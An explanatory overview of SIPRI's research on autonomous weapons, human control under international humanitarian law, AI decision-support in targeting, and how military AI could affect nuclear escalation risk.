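# SIPRI's research on military AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear stability

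## SIPRI and its work on military AI

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) studies armed conflict, weapons and arms control. It was founded on 1 July 1966, according to its annual accounts, *Årsredovisning för räkenskapsåret 2024* (2025). The Swedish Parliament had decided to create it, and the Yearbook of SIPRI (1987) states that the occasion was Sweden's 150 years of unbroken peace. About 100 people work at the institute in Solna, just outside Stockholm. They use publicly available material, such as budgets, company brochures and official statements. The institute is best known for its yearly figures on military spending, arms transfers and nuclear arsenals.

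Military AI is a smaller and newer part of SIPRI's work. The term covers technologies ranging from software that picks out vehicles in drone footage to aircraft that fly themselves, but SIPRI's researchers have mostly studied two questions. One is how much of an attack people can hand over to a machine while still obeying the law and controlling the result. The other is whether AI makes nuclear war more likely. Vincent Boulanin, a French and Swedish political scientist, has led much of the research on both.

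### Basic terms

In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) define autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its surroundings. Some experts measure autonomy by how far people take part in the task, others by how sophisticated the machine's decision-making is, and others by which functions run by themselves. Boulanin and Verbruggen use the last approach. The same drone may land on its own, which worries hardly anyone, and choose its own targets, which worries many people, so calling the whole aircraft "autonomous" hides which function is the concern. The degree of human control over a function can also change during a single mission.

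The older "loop" terms describe the person's role. A human is "in the loop" when the system needs human input at some stage of the task, such as an operator's approval before each shot. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts independently while someone watches and can step in if it malfunctions. "Out of the loop" means that nobody can intervene. These labels are coarse, because someone supervising a gun that fires within seconds may have a stop button but no time to press it.

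An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN documents also use the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The definition above is close to the American one and to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war. Britain's 2017 definition was much stricter, requiring the machine to understand a commander's higher-level intent and choose a course of action from several alternatives. A naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself is an AWS under the first definition but hardly qualifies under the British one, because it cannot understand a commander's intent. Governments therefore sometimes disagree about whether such weapons already exist because they define them differently.

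A decision-support system is software that analyses data and suggests targets or actions to a person, who then decides. Human control here means the measures people use to keep the use of force and its effects within limits they have chosen.

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians. States discuss how these rules apply to autonomous weapons in meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. They took up the subject in 2013, held informal meetings for three years, and have held formal talks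 in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) since 2017. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them.

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to build up their forces. It rests largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that trusts its missiles to survive can wait when a warning comes in, rather than fire early for fear of losing them. Counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's military forces and above all its nuclear weapons, matters because it threatens this capability. Stability also depends on nuclear command and control, which comprises the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry nuclear orders.

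### From 1987 to the present programme

SIPRI's first book on military AI, *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Allan Din, appeared in 1987, a quarter of a century before the debate over "killer robots". Its publisher described it as the first broad overview of machine intelligence in the context of international security. The background was the Strategic Defense Initiative, a US plan for a shield against ballistic missiles that would have needed computers to make decisions at great speed. Randolph Nikutta wrote about the automated battlefield, and Herbert Lin about the software problems of strategic defence. A good part of the book was about how AI could help arms control. Torleiv Orhaug wrote about monitoring treaties by computer, and Din about ARMCO-1, an "expert system" (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) for nuclear arms control.

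The next entry after Din in SIPRI's list of autonomous-weapons publications dates from November 2015. The list omits a shorter piece from between the two, a section on governing autonomous weapons that Ian Anthony and Chris Holland wrote for the 2014 SIPRI Yearbook. It appeared in the chapter by Anthony, Grip and Holland, *Conventional arms control and military confidence building*. CCW states had just agreed to put the matter on their work programme. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition that wants a ban, describes the piece in *The governance of autonomous weapons* as SIPRI's first chapter on fully autonomous weapons. The coalition also quotes Anthony and Holland's conclusion that the legal framework must develop "adequately in response" to the technology and to the calls for a moratorium or ban.

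Boulanin arrived that same year. He had just finished a doctorate in Paris on how European arms companies were moving into the security business, according to the European Science-Media Hub's profile *Vincent Boulanin*. So he came to autonomous weapons from the study of industry and of how societies define threats. His November 2015 paper dealt with the legal reviews states carry out before adopting a new weapon. The 2017 mapping study reflects his training, with a full chapter on where the relevant inventions come from. Reports on human control and on IHL followed from 2020. He now directs SIPRI's Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme, and SIPRI's staff page *Dr Vincent Boulanin* lists a briefing to the UN Security Council and several presentations to the GGE. His colleagues in the programme include Alexander Blanchard, Netta Goussac, Laura Bruun and Jules Palayer. By SIPRI's anniversary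 year, the subject had its own chapter in the Yearbook, according to SIPRI's published summary (2026).

Two groups of specialists, writing several years apart, produced SIPRI's research on AI and nuclear weapons. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) gathered perspectives from Europe and North America. Lora Saalman then edited a volume on East Asia and Petr Topychkanov one on South Asia. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) brought the project's work together. SIPRI's list of AI publications has no further nuclear title until September 2024. Much of the newer research comes from a different team, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme, which also tracks the world's nuclear arsenals. Its main authors are Vladislav Chernavskikh, Fei Su and Wilfred Wan, and Palayer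 from the AI programme wrote one of the 2025 papers with Chernavskikh. "SIPRI's view" of AI and nuclear weapons is therefore shorthand for the work of both groups, and the institute's Governing Board expressly takes no responsibility for the views in its publications.

### Methods

The 2017 mapping study is based on a dataset of 381 military systems with some autonomous function. Boulanin and Verbruggen compiled it from trade guides, company websites, press reports, scientific articles, interviews and YouTube videos. They looked for at least three independent sources on each system but often could not find them, and they colour-coded the entries by reliability. They covered twelve countries, chosen as major arms producers, and left out most guided munitions because mapping those would have required a separate study. More than half of the entries, 195, are unarmed.

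A collection like this is good evidence that a capability exists and that someone is building or selling it. It cannot give the world total of autonomous weapons, and comparisons between countries are risky because an exporter that advertises freely will have more entries than a secretive army. Open sources also reveal little about what a weapon's software does or whether soldiers ever switch on the autonomous mode. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate, as Boulanin and Verbruggen note.

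Interviews fill some of these gaps. Boulanin used them for a 2016 primer on autonomy, and he and Verbruggen used them again in 2017. Engineers and officers can explain why a technology fails in practice or why a commander distrusts it, information that rarely appears in brochures. But these were background conversations, so readers usually cannot trace a claim to a person and judge how that person would know.

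For the nuclear project of 2019 and 2020, the researchers worked region by region, holding workshops and collecting essays by specialists from each. This method suits the subject because much of the harm comes from perceptions. If experts in one country believe that a rival's AI threatens their missiles, that belief can shape policy whether or not it is true. The method is much less useful for studying the technology itself, because nuclear command systems are secret. An academic's account of what a government fears is also weaker evidence than the government's own files, and the organisers' choice of whom to invite can affect which views are recorded.

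Closed dialogues have become a regular part of SIPRI's work. "A large share of SIPRI's work happens beyond public view," according to its *Annual Review 2025* (2026). In February 2025 the institute held a workshop on bias in military AI with participants from governments, the ICRC, the AI company OpenAI and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces. Two meetings on AI and nuclear weapons followed in June and September. In September 2026, SIPRI (2026) reported, officials from defence and foreign ministries met industry representatives in Stockholm to discuss how to bring IHL into the design and purchase of military AI. Experts from NATO and the UN's disarmament research institute also attended. Officials will probably speak more frankly in closed meetings than in public at the UN, but outsiders cannot check what anyone said or see which participants influenced the conclusions.

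In *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture*, SIPRI researchers Blanchard and Bruun (2026) warn of a related danger, that companies invited into international policymaking for their expertise may end up with undue influence over rules and standards. They argue that formal state control is not enough protection and that officials must know enough to set the terms of the companies' involvement. Their paper is about multilateral talks, but the same concern applies to any research institute that consults the firms whose products it helps governments to regulate. Publishing lists of participants would partly address it.

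### Funding and independence

In 1987 SIPRI described itself as financed mainly by the Swedish Parliament. Its accounts for 2025 show that the parliamentary core grant provided 28.4 million of its 112.6 million Swedish kronor in operating income, or about a quarter. External projects brought in 78.9 million, about 70 per cent. The Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government to increase support to peace and security research* (2025) announced a further 14 million kronor for that year. The core grant did not change from 2024, so any of this money received in 2025 must be recorded under another heading, and Sweden's true share is probably higher than a quarter.

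SIPRI's project funding is tied to specific topics, and much of the money for its work on autonomous weapons has come from governments. In the 2017 study, Boulanin and Verbruggen thank the foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland, four countries that take part in the CCW talks the study was meant to inform. The study also compares Switzerland's proposed definition of an autonomous weapon with others. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation with no seat in the negotiations, funded the nuclear project of 2019 and 2020.

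Boulanin and Verbruggen thank the sponsors for supporting "independent research and analysis", state that the views in the report are "solely those of the authors", and name their three outside reviewers. These safeguards let readers see who paid for the report and who is responsible for its text. They do not show who chose the research question, where a funder's influence is more likely to be felt. A foreign ministry preparing for talks in Geneva wants research that is useful in those talks, and may be less interested in a study of whether the talks are worth holding.

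Sweden has even closer ties to the institute. Its government adopted SIPRI's statutes and appoints its auditors, one of whom works at the foreign ministry, according to SIPRI's *Annual Report 2024*. However, the Governing Board is drawn from several continents, and its members in 2025 included people from Ghana, Singapore, Egypt, India and the United States. None of these ties shows that a government has altered a finding, but they are a reason to read SIPRI's policy recommendations with more care than its data, which others can check against the same open sources.

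### Civilian AI

The programme has recently moved beyond weapons. In November 2025 Boulanin and Palayer, with Charles Ovink, published SIPRI's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, part of a joint initiative with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs that received European Union funding. They distinguish deliberate misuse from accidents and from slower "structural" effects on society. Their examples of misuse include a faked audio recording that spread days before Slovakia's 2023 election, criminals who used Anthropic's Claude model for data theft and extortion, and commercial drones that armies turned into weapons against the manufacturer's stated wishes. They favour "responsible innovation", in which developers look for such dangers while designing a system and try to reduce them. To find out how much developers already do this, they held six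 closed roundtables with companies and four with university teachers, as well as workshops for graduate students and other events. Smaller firms commonly told them that dual-use risks, which arise when civilian technology also serves military or harmful ends, were rarely a top priority. The largest developers did more, but their efforts were uneven and they were not very open about their methods. They conclude that self-regulation will not be enough and that governments must set minimum standards together, since a company that takes precautions alone bears costs that its rivals avoid. The consultations provide stronger evidence for the report's account of developers' practices than for its proposed remedy, because the report does not test whether responsible innovation lowers the rate of misuse.

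## What SIPRI found about autonomy in weapons and how it would limit it

### The 2017 count

At least 154 of the 381 systems in the 2017 dataset had autonomy in some step of targeting, from identifying and tracking a target to selecting or attacking it. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that 50 of these only advised an operator, who decided whether to fire. Another 49 could attack without direct human involvement. It was unclear from open sources whether another 31, mostly air defence systems, could fire by themselves. The remaining 24 were not known to be armed and mainly passed target information to weapons or a headquarters.

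Not all of these models were in service, because the dataset also covers prototypes, abandoned projects and retired equipment. It lists 17 active protection systems, for example, which shoot down rockets and missiles aimed at armoured vehicles. All 17 could do this without human help once switched on, but armed forces were using only seven.

Most of the weapons that could attack by themselves were defensive, because an incoming missile leaves very little time for a decision. An active protection system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away. Waiting for a person's approval would make the system useless. By 2017 some types had spread much further than others:

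| Type of weapon | What it attacks | Spread in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic air defence systems | Missiles, rockets and aircraft | At least 89 countries |
| Active protection systems | Projectiles aimed at a vehicle | 10 countries |
| Robotic sentry guns | People near a border or base | 4 countries, two of them only reportedly |
| Loitering weapons able to attack autonomously | Mainly radars | Four models, all Israeli: the Harpy (6 users), the Harop (5), the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K (1 each) |

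A loitering weapon circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded that this was the only type of offensive weapon known to find and attack targets autonomously, though most models were remotely controlled. The United States, Germany and Britain had all begun work on autonomous versions and cancelled them. The reasons included cost, technical problems and controversy over letting a machine choose targets. The US Air Force was also reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

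The 2017 conclusion about the "only offensive type" of autonomous weapon depends on the dataset leaving out guided munitions. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe one guided munition, the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile, that was already in service and worked in much the same way as that type. Its operator could assign it an area and a type of target, and the missile then searched for armoured vehicles by radar. If Brimstone counts as an autonomous weapon, the 2017 conclusion is too narrow.

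Militaries that own weapons with an autonomous mode also do not always use it. When Azerbaijan struck six Armenian targets with the Harop in April 2016, its forces reportedly kept an operator in control. The South Korean company DODAAM built its Super aEgis II sentry gun to fire without human approval, but prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. According to the company, every user had set the gun to require a human command to fire.

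### How the weapons recognised targets

Automatic target recognition software, which dates from the 1970s, picks out targets from sensor data. In 2017 it still worked by comparing an object's measured features, such as its shape, heat or sound, with a library of stored signatures. If it found a match, it ranked the object against any others by preset rules, then alerted an operator or fired. It often recognised tanks by their shape and height, and submarines by their noise. It could not learn new signatures in the field.

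This can work well without understanding what the object is. The Phalanx, a gun that protects warships, checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship, and whether its speed is within a set range. Few things other than missiles meet all three conditions over open sea.

Target recognition was less reliable on land. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a review which found that it worked reliably in good weather against a plain background, but that false detections rose sharply in bad weather or clutter. Developers needed examples of each target against every background the weapon might meet. Such data hardly existed for many targets, especially people, and much of what did exist was secret. Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, could improve recognition, but engineers could not reliably predict how it would handle inputs unlike its training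 data. It had therefore not been used for target recognition outside the laboratory.

Even when a system matched a target correctly, it did not assess most of what the law requires. A sentry gun could detect a person by heat and movement but could not tell a soldier from a farmer. One retired model, Samsung's SGR-A1, could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender, but none of the systems could judge whether civilians were near a target.

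### What has changed since

These findings are now dated. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes AI as embedded in a growing number of deployed weapons, including uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and submarines, and battlefield platforms that help with targeting in real time. *The Integration Of AI-Empowered Autonomous Weapon Systems In European Defence* says that loitering munitions in Ukraine use AI to recognise targets and to navigate in contested environments. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, SIPRI's Blanchard calls autonomous weapons "a battlefield reality", based on the war in Ukraine.

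The 2017 claim that machine learning remained experimental in targeting is therefore out of date. It is harder to establish how often weapons now choose their targets without human help. A drone may use AI only to stay on course or to follow a tank that its pilot has already picked, yet its maker may advertise it in the same words as a drone that selects its own targets.

The change also weakens one argument for human control, and further improvements in the software would weaken it more. When the mapping study appeared, SIPRI quoted Verbruggen as saying that people had to remain the arbiters of targeting decisions "given the limitations of current technology". SIPRI's next major report based its case for human control on a problem that better recognition does not remove.

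### The core problem and three kinds of control

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) wrote *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* jointly for SIPRI and the ICRC, after a two-day workshop with outside experts. They argue that the problem with autonomous weapons lies in what triggers them. A person using a rifle or a remotely piloted drone chooses the target and the moment to strike. An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something in the environment that matches its target profile, so the person who activated it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

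This holds even for the simplest weapon with fixed rules, because a predictable rule has unpredictable results when nobody knows what will meet its conditions. Machine learning also adds uncertainty about how the software itself will behave.

Boulanin and colleagues argue that this raises three difficulties under IHL. First, the law requires value judgements, such as whether expected civilian deaths are excessive, while the weapon works from measurements. Second, a lawful target can become unlawful between activation and attack, for instance when soldiers leave a house and a family returns. Third, attackers must be able to limit a weapon's effects, which they can do only if they can reasonably foresee them.

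The remedy combines three kinds of control. Controls on the weapon's parameters limit the types of target it can attack, where and for how long it can operate, and the effects it can have. They also include a fail-safe such as self-destruction. Controls on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart, either by using it in an empty area or by setting up barriers, warnings and exclusion zones. Controls through human–machine interaction let people supervise the weapon, veto an attack or switch it off. Most situations will need all three, but where one is weak the others can be made stricter. Together, they should leave the user reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and still exercising judgement over the particular attack.

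### An illustration: one loitering munition

In this illustration, which uses invented figures, an army wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar with a munition that homes in on radar signals.

The planners first set the munition's parameters. They load the signature of one military radar model, so that an airport's radar will not match. They confine the search to a square ten kilometres across and to 30 minutes, although the Harpy NG can fly for nine hours. A longer search would find more radars, but it would also leave more time for the situation on the ground to change. If the munition finds nothing or strays outside the square, it destroys itself.

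Next the planners consider the environment. A radar parked beside a clinic emits the same signal as one in the desert, so they cannot judge from the signal whether an attack would be proportionate. The army could put up fences and warning signs around its own base, but in enemy territory it has to rely on recent reconnaissance showing that the square is empty. If people live there, the planners must choose a smaller area, supervise more closely or use another weapon.

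Then they decide who will watch. An operator follows the munition by video link and can call off the dive until a few seconds before impact. Boulanin and colleagues warn that one person cannot do all the watching, and cite a formula from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

*N*ₕ = *N*ᵥ + *N*ₚ + 1

Here *N*ₕ is the number of people needed, *N*ᵥ is the number of vehicles and *N*ₚ is the number of payloads they carry. The extra person is a safety officer. One munition with one warhead needs three people. Fifty such munitions would need 101 if the formula were applied literally, which would defeat much of the purpose of a swarm.

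Finally, the enemy may jam the video link. If the munition then aborts, the army loses a main advantage of autonomy, a weapon that keeps working when communications fail. If it carries on, nobody can stop it. Boulanin and colleagues would allow unsupervised attacks on equipment in limited cases, when the other two kinds of control already make the user reasonably certain that no protected person or object is at risk. By that reasoning, the munition might continue over an empty desert but should abort near a town.

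The answer would be different if the weapon targeted people instead of radars. A soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds, and restricting the weapon to a narrow target profile or an empty area doesn't solve that problem. Boulanin and colleagues expect weapons used against people to require stronger human involvement in all circumstances, possibly even remote control, in which case the weapon would no longer be autonomous.

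### Is "human control" too vague?

A common objection is that "human control" means whatever a government wants it to mean. States in the GGE agreed in 2019 that the human element was important and that they needed to clarify what type and degree of human involvement it required. Netta Goussac, who co-wrote the 2020 report, acknowledged in SIPRI's press release (2020) that this "has always been the difficult question" and offered the three kinds of control as practical guidance for answering it.

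The reply is partly convincing. Negotiators can write a rule about loiter time or target types, and an inspector can check whether a weapon has a working deactivation function. But the standard the measures are supposed to meet, "reasonable certainty", is not quantified, so two commanders could follow the steps above and disagree about whether week-old reconnaissance is good enough. Boulanin and colleagues deliberately leave some of this open. They found no combination of measures that suits every situation, and they think fixing the criteria in technical detail might be counterproductive because the technology will change. They favour limits on specific types of weapon and on the circumstances of their use. The two-tier approach that states now discuss is based on a similar division.

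### What the law permits, prohibits and requires

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) argue that existing law already limits autonomy in weapons, and derive three conditions from it. Users must be able to foresee reliably whether the weapon's effects would break the rules. They must be able to operate it so that its effects comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Investigators must be able to trace what it did back to the people responsible. A weapon that fails the second condition would be unlawful to use, and one that fails the first most likely would be. Some experts also think existing law is enough, but that any limit on autonomy comes from the technology. They expect users to need less control over weapons as the weapons become more capable, and think the ordinary duty to take feasible precautions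 will be sufficient.

An autonomous weapon is therefore not illegal merely because it is autonomous. It is less clear what the law requires of the people involved with it, and Boulanin and colleagues found no general answer in IHL. They trace the dispute to two readings. In the first, IHL regulates effects, and armed forces may divide work between people and machines however they like if the results are lawful. In the second, IHL also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves.

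Suppose tests showed that a munition made fewer unlawful strikes than trained soldiers do. Under the first reading, an army could let it work alone and might even have a moral reason to. Under the second, the army still could not, because a person has to weigh the lives at stake. Better software would reduce the practical difference between the two readings, but it would not settle which is right.

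Ethical arguments divide in a similar way. Those based on results favour whatever harms fewer civilians. Those based on duty require a person to make the decision to kill, be answerable for it and be free to show mercy even where the law would allow an attack. According to the 2020 report, a strict version of the duty argument would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that shoot down missiles and other uninhabited military objects. In 2021 SIPRI's researchers asked governments to be open about which argument they rely on. This is useful because enough testing could satisfy a state that cares only about results, but not one that objects to delegating the decision at all.

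Interpretations also differ on when an attack begins. On one interpretation, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target, at which point there may be no person involved. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues hold that it begins when the weapon is activated, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on. On their view, the commander in the illustration must be able to justify the whole 30-minute search before launch.

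Existing law applies to autonomous weapons and excludes some weapons and uses without a new treaty, so the objection that it suffices is partly right. But governments that agree on the text disagree about what a commander must personally do, and repeating the text will not settle that. A new treaty may not be necessary, because shared interpretations or published military practice might resolve this disagreement. SIPRI avoids prejudging the choice in its legal reports.

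### Who answers for violations

The weapon cannot be held to account, since IHL binds people and the parties to a conflict. But many people contribute to each strike. If the munition in the illustration destroyed an airport's radar, the cause might be that the signature library contained an error, a planner drew the area too large, or a commander trusted old intelligence. Governments have agreed that humans must remain responsible, but have not settled whether that means one person or several, or how their contributions combine. The same event can also raise separate legal questions about the state's responsibility and an individual's criminal guilt.

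This is why traceability appears among the 2021 conditions. Without a record of who set which limits and what the sensors detected, a court could not tell an honest mistake from recklessness. The remedy has to start long before a weapon is used, with designers who build in such records and with legal reviews of new weapons. SIPRI published a report on accountability by Marta Bo, Bruun and Boulanin in October 2022, and another by Bruun, Bo and Goussac in March 2023 on what IHL permits, prohibits and requires.

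### Software that recommends targets

Laws on autonomous weapons would matter less if armies kept a person in charge of every attack but let software tell that person whom to attack. Boulanin and colleagues anticipated this problem in their 2020 report. They adopt a scale that starts with people deliberating about every target before any use of force. Further along, a system offers a list of targets to choose from, or picks one and asks for approval. They argue that if the person only rubber-stamps the machine's suggestion, such systems are in effect autonomous weapons "masquerading" as remote-controlled ones.

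Some participants in the debate have since argued that decision-support systems raise many of the same legal and humanitarian concerns as autonomous weapons and belong within the GGE's mandate. SIPRI cites Israel's reported use of AI in targeting decisions as an example. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, by Blanchard and Bruun (SIPRI, June 2025), compares the two technologies. It examines how each affects people's role in decisions to use force, what risks of unintended harm each brings and which legal questions each raises. It also maps where each operates in the targeting cycle, the sequence of steps from choosing an objective to assessing a strike. Its purpose is to establish where existing policies already apply.

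The 2020 controls carry over only partly to decision-support systems. A limit on loiter time, for example, does not apply to software that displays a list of names. The user of such a system knows the target before the attack, so the core problem of autonomous weapons does not arise. But the operator may not be making a real decision if they have too little time to check a recommendation or cannot see what it is based on. Simply extending the rules for autonomous weapons to this software would therefore miss some of its risks, while excluding it would let an army avoid those rules by adding an approval button. The 2021 legal report had already raised the broader possibility that states might develop norms to preserve human agency in applying IHL, whatever the technology.

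Operators can also make bad decisions when their information is correct. On 3 July 1988 the combat system aboard the American warship *Vincennes* correctly showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, took it for a fighter diving towards them and shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Boulanin and Verbruggen use the case to show that human supervision does not guarantee safety when training is poor or a display is too hard to read in an emergency. Rules for decision-support systems would have to cover training, display design and the time an operator has to question what the screen shows.

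## How SIPRI thinks AI affects the risk of nuclear war

### The 2019–20 project

The workshops behind SIPRI's three regional volumes on AI and nuclear weapons took place in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York. In the June 2020 synthesis, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues argued that competing over military AI and adopting it prematurely could both make nuclear war more likely.

A state that fears a rival will use AI to find its missile launchers may build more launchers or plan to fire its missiles sooner. A government worried about falling behind may also put an AI system into its nuclear forces before its engineers know how the system fails or how an enemy could deceive it.

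Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues asked nuclear-armed states to learn more about AI, be more open about how they use it, cooperate on its safety problems and its uses in arms control, and agree on limits to AI in nuclear forces. Agreeing on limits is the hardest of these, and in its 2025 papers SIPRI mostly tries to say what the limits should be.

### What AI can do in nuclear forces

SIPRI returned to the subject in September 2024 with Vladislav Chernavskikh's paper *Nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence*, which compared the technology's potential with its practical limits. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) described three main uses of AI in nuclear command and control: searching sensor data for signs of an attack, helping to aim weapons, and organising information for decision-makers.

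AI is much better at some of these tasks than others. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the missile's path follows physical laws. But there is almost no data for judging whether the government that fired it wants a wider war, because there have been so few nuclear crises. Chernavskikh also stressed that users often cannot tell how a model reached its output. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so any list of their weaknesses from that year dates quickly. The shortage of data is a more lasting problem, because even a better model cannot be checked against nuclear wars that never happened.

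Little is publicly known about how nuclear-armed states currently use AI in their nuclear forces. American laboratories use it in simulations that help keep existing warheads safe and reliable. China is building a layered early-warning network and India has reportedly negotiated to buy Russian radars, but Su, Wan and colleagues found no direct evidence of AI in either effort. As of October 2025, they knew of no autonomous nuclear weapon in operation, but Russia is developing the Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously. Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical".

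### Three routes to escalation

Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, examine AI in conventional forces. Armies are adopting AI much faster there than in nuclear systems, which are the subject of most public discussion. Conventional AI matters for nuclear risk because the two kinds of force share equipment. For example, the same American satellites detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either type of warhead. An attack meant to weaken a conventional force can therefore look like the start of a nuclear attack.

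SIPRI researchers identify three ways AI can lead to escalation. It can shorten the time leaders have to decide, its opaque recommendations can bias them towards acting, and autonomous conventional weapons can threaten the forces a country needs to retaliate.

This example uses invented countries and figures. Arden has several hundred nuclear weapons. Its neighbour Brava has 60, all on missiles carried by lorries. A missile takes eight minutes to fly between the two countries. After a border clash, both armies go on alert.

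The first route begins with Arden's planning software, which cuts the time needed to prepare an air strike from a day to an hour. Brava's generals can no longer count on a day's warning, so they persuade their president to settle possible responses in advance. When Arden fires a conventional missile at an airbase near Brava's nuclear headquarters, the president has eight minutes to judge whether it carries a nuclear warhead. A phone call to Arden might establish that it doesn't, but the plan leaves no time for one, and the president orders the nuclear forces to prepare for launch.

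The second route is through the advice the president receives. Brava's decision-support system combines radar tracks, intercepted messages and troop movements, and estimates an 85 per cent chance of an attack on the nuclear forces. It recommends sending the missile lorries out of their garages. The radar tracks are accurate, but the system is guessing Arden's intentions from old exercises. The president can't see which data produced the figure, and the officers who might question it are busy. The lorries move, and Arden's software classifies the movement as preparation for a first strike.

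On the third route, Arden sends autonomous drones to hunt for conventional rocket launchers in the forests where Brava hides its 60 nuclear missiles. Arden may not be targeting the nuclear missiles. But if the drones destroyed 50 of them, Arden's missile defences might stop the rest. Brava's commanders fear they will lose the missiles unless they use them, so they advise the president to fire one at the drone base.

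People make every decision in this story, so the crisis could stop at several points. For instance, an independent radar might contradict the software, or Brava's law might require several officials to approve a launch. Chernavskikh and Palayer recommend this kind of layered authorisation. They note that France, Russia and the United States let one leader order a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective decision.

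### Which countries face the most danger

The risk also depends on how quickly a country can launch. Russia and the United States keep some missiles ready to fire within minutes, which allows them to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads land. This makes a false alarm more dangerous than in a country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles, as China and India have traditionally done. Both also promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But the United States says China may be moving towards launch on warning, and some analysts see a similar shift in India's practice of sealing missiles in canisters with warheads already attached.

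Small arsenals are more vulnerable than large ones. An attacker needs far more than good software to destroy submarines, missile silos and scattered airbases at once. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to survive in the near term, but they are more worried about India, Pakistan and North Korea. The third route is therefore weakest between the United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals.

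Fear that AI will make nuclear forces vulnerable can affect policy even if those forces would survive an attack. A May 2024 report from America's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued for mobile land-based missiles in case AI and new sensors make submarines easier to find. Chernavskikh and Palayer think concern about increasingly autonomous American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. This is the competitive pattern SIPRI described in 2020, though AI's contribution is hard to separate from that of better missiles and ordinary rivalry.

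### New risks or old ones made worse?

Chernavskikh and Palayer ask whether AI creates new risks, worsens existing ones or changes the nature of escalation. They leave the question open, but most of their evidence suggests that AI worsens existing risks. People trusted automated systems too much long before machine learning. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was wrong. Governments have also feared for their retaliatory forces since the early Cold War.

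The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan shows how hard it is to isolate AI's effect. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, reportedly with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an airbase near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nearly all of the time pressure came from the missile's speed and the short distance. Su, Wan and colleagues conclude only that the experience gives Pakistan a strong incentive to add AI to its own response.

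The war in Ukraine partly tests the third route. Ukrainian drones with AI guidance damaged Russian strategic bombers and early-warning radar sites, both part of Russia's nuclear forces. In November 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to mention drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use, yet it did not use nuclear weapons in response to the later strikes on its bombers. However, Russia has a large and varied arsenal, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a country with 60 warheads would do.

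AI recommendations that nobody can explain are the best candidate for a new risk. A general who misreads a radar screen can be asked why, but a model may be unable to explain its reasoning reliably, and an enemy may have tampered with its data. If AI only makes an old risk worse, governments can start with remedies they already know, such as hotlines and lower alert levels, but they have less experience with advice that nobody can explain.

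### The case that AI makes nuclear war less likely

Supporters of AI in nuclear command point out that tired officers now have to make sense of incomplete data within minutes, and that they make mistakes, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. An AI system that compared data from every available sensor might have caught that error. It might also have shown Petrov that no other evidence supported the alarm.

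General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which controls America's nuclear forces, argued in 2024 that AI would help commanders understand a situation faster and improve deterrence, provided that people still made the decision. For example, if a warning leaves ten minutes and software cuts the analysis from six minutes to one, the president has nine minutes to think instead of four. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation wrote in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that reliable monitoring by AI could also reduce distrust between nuclear powers, since each would know more about what the other was doing.

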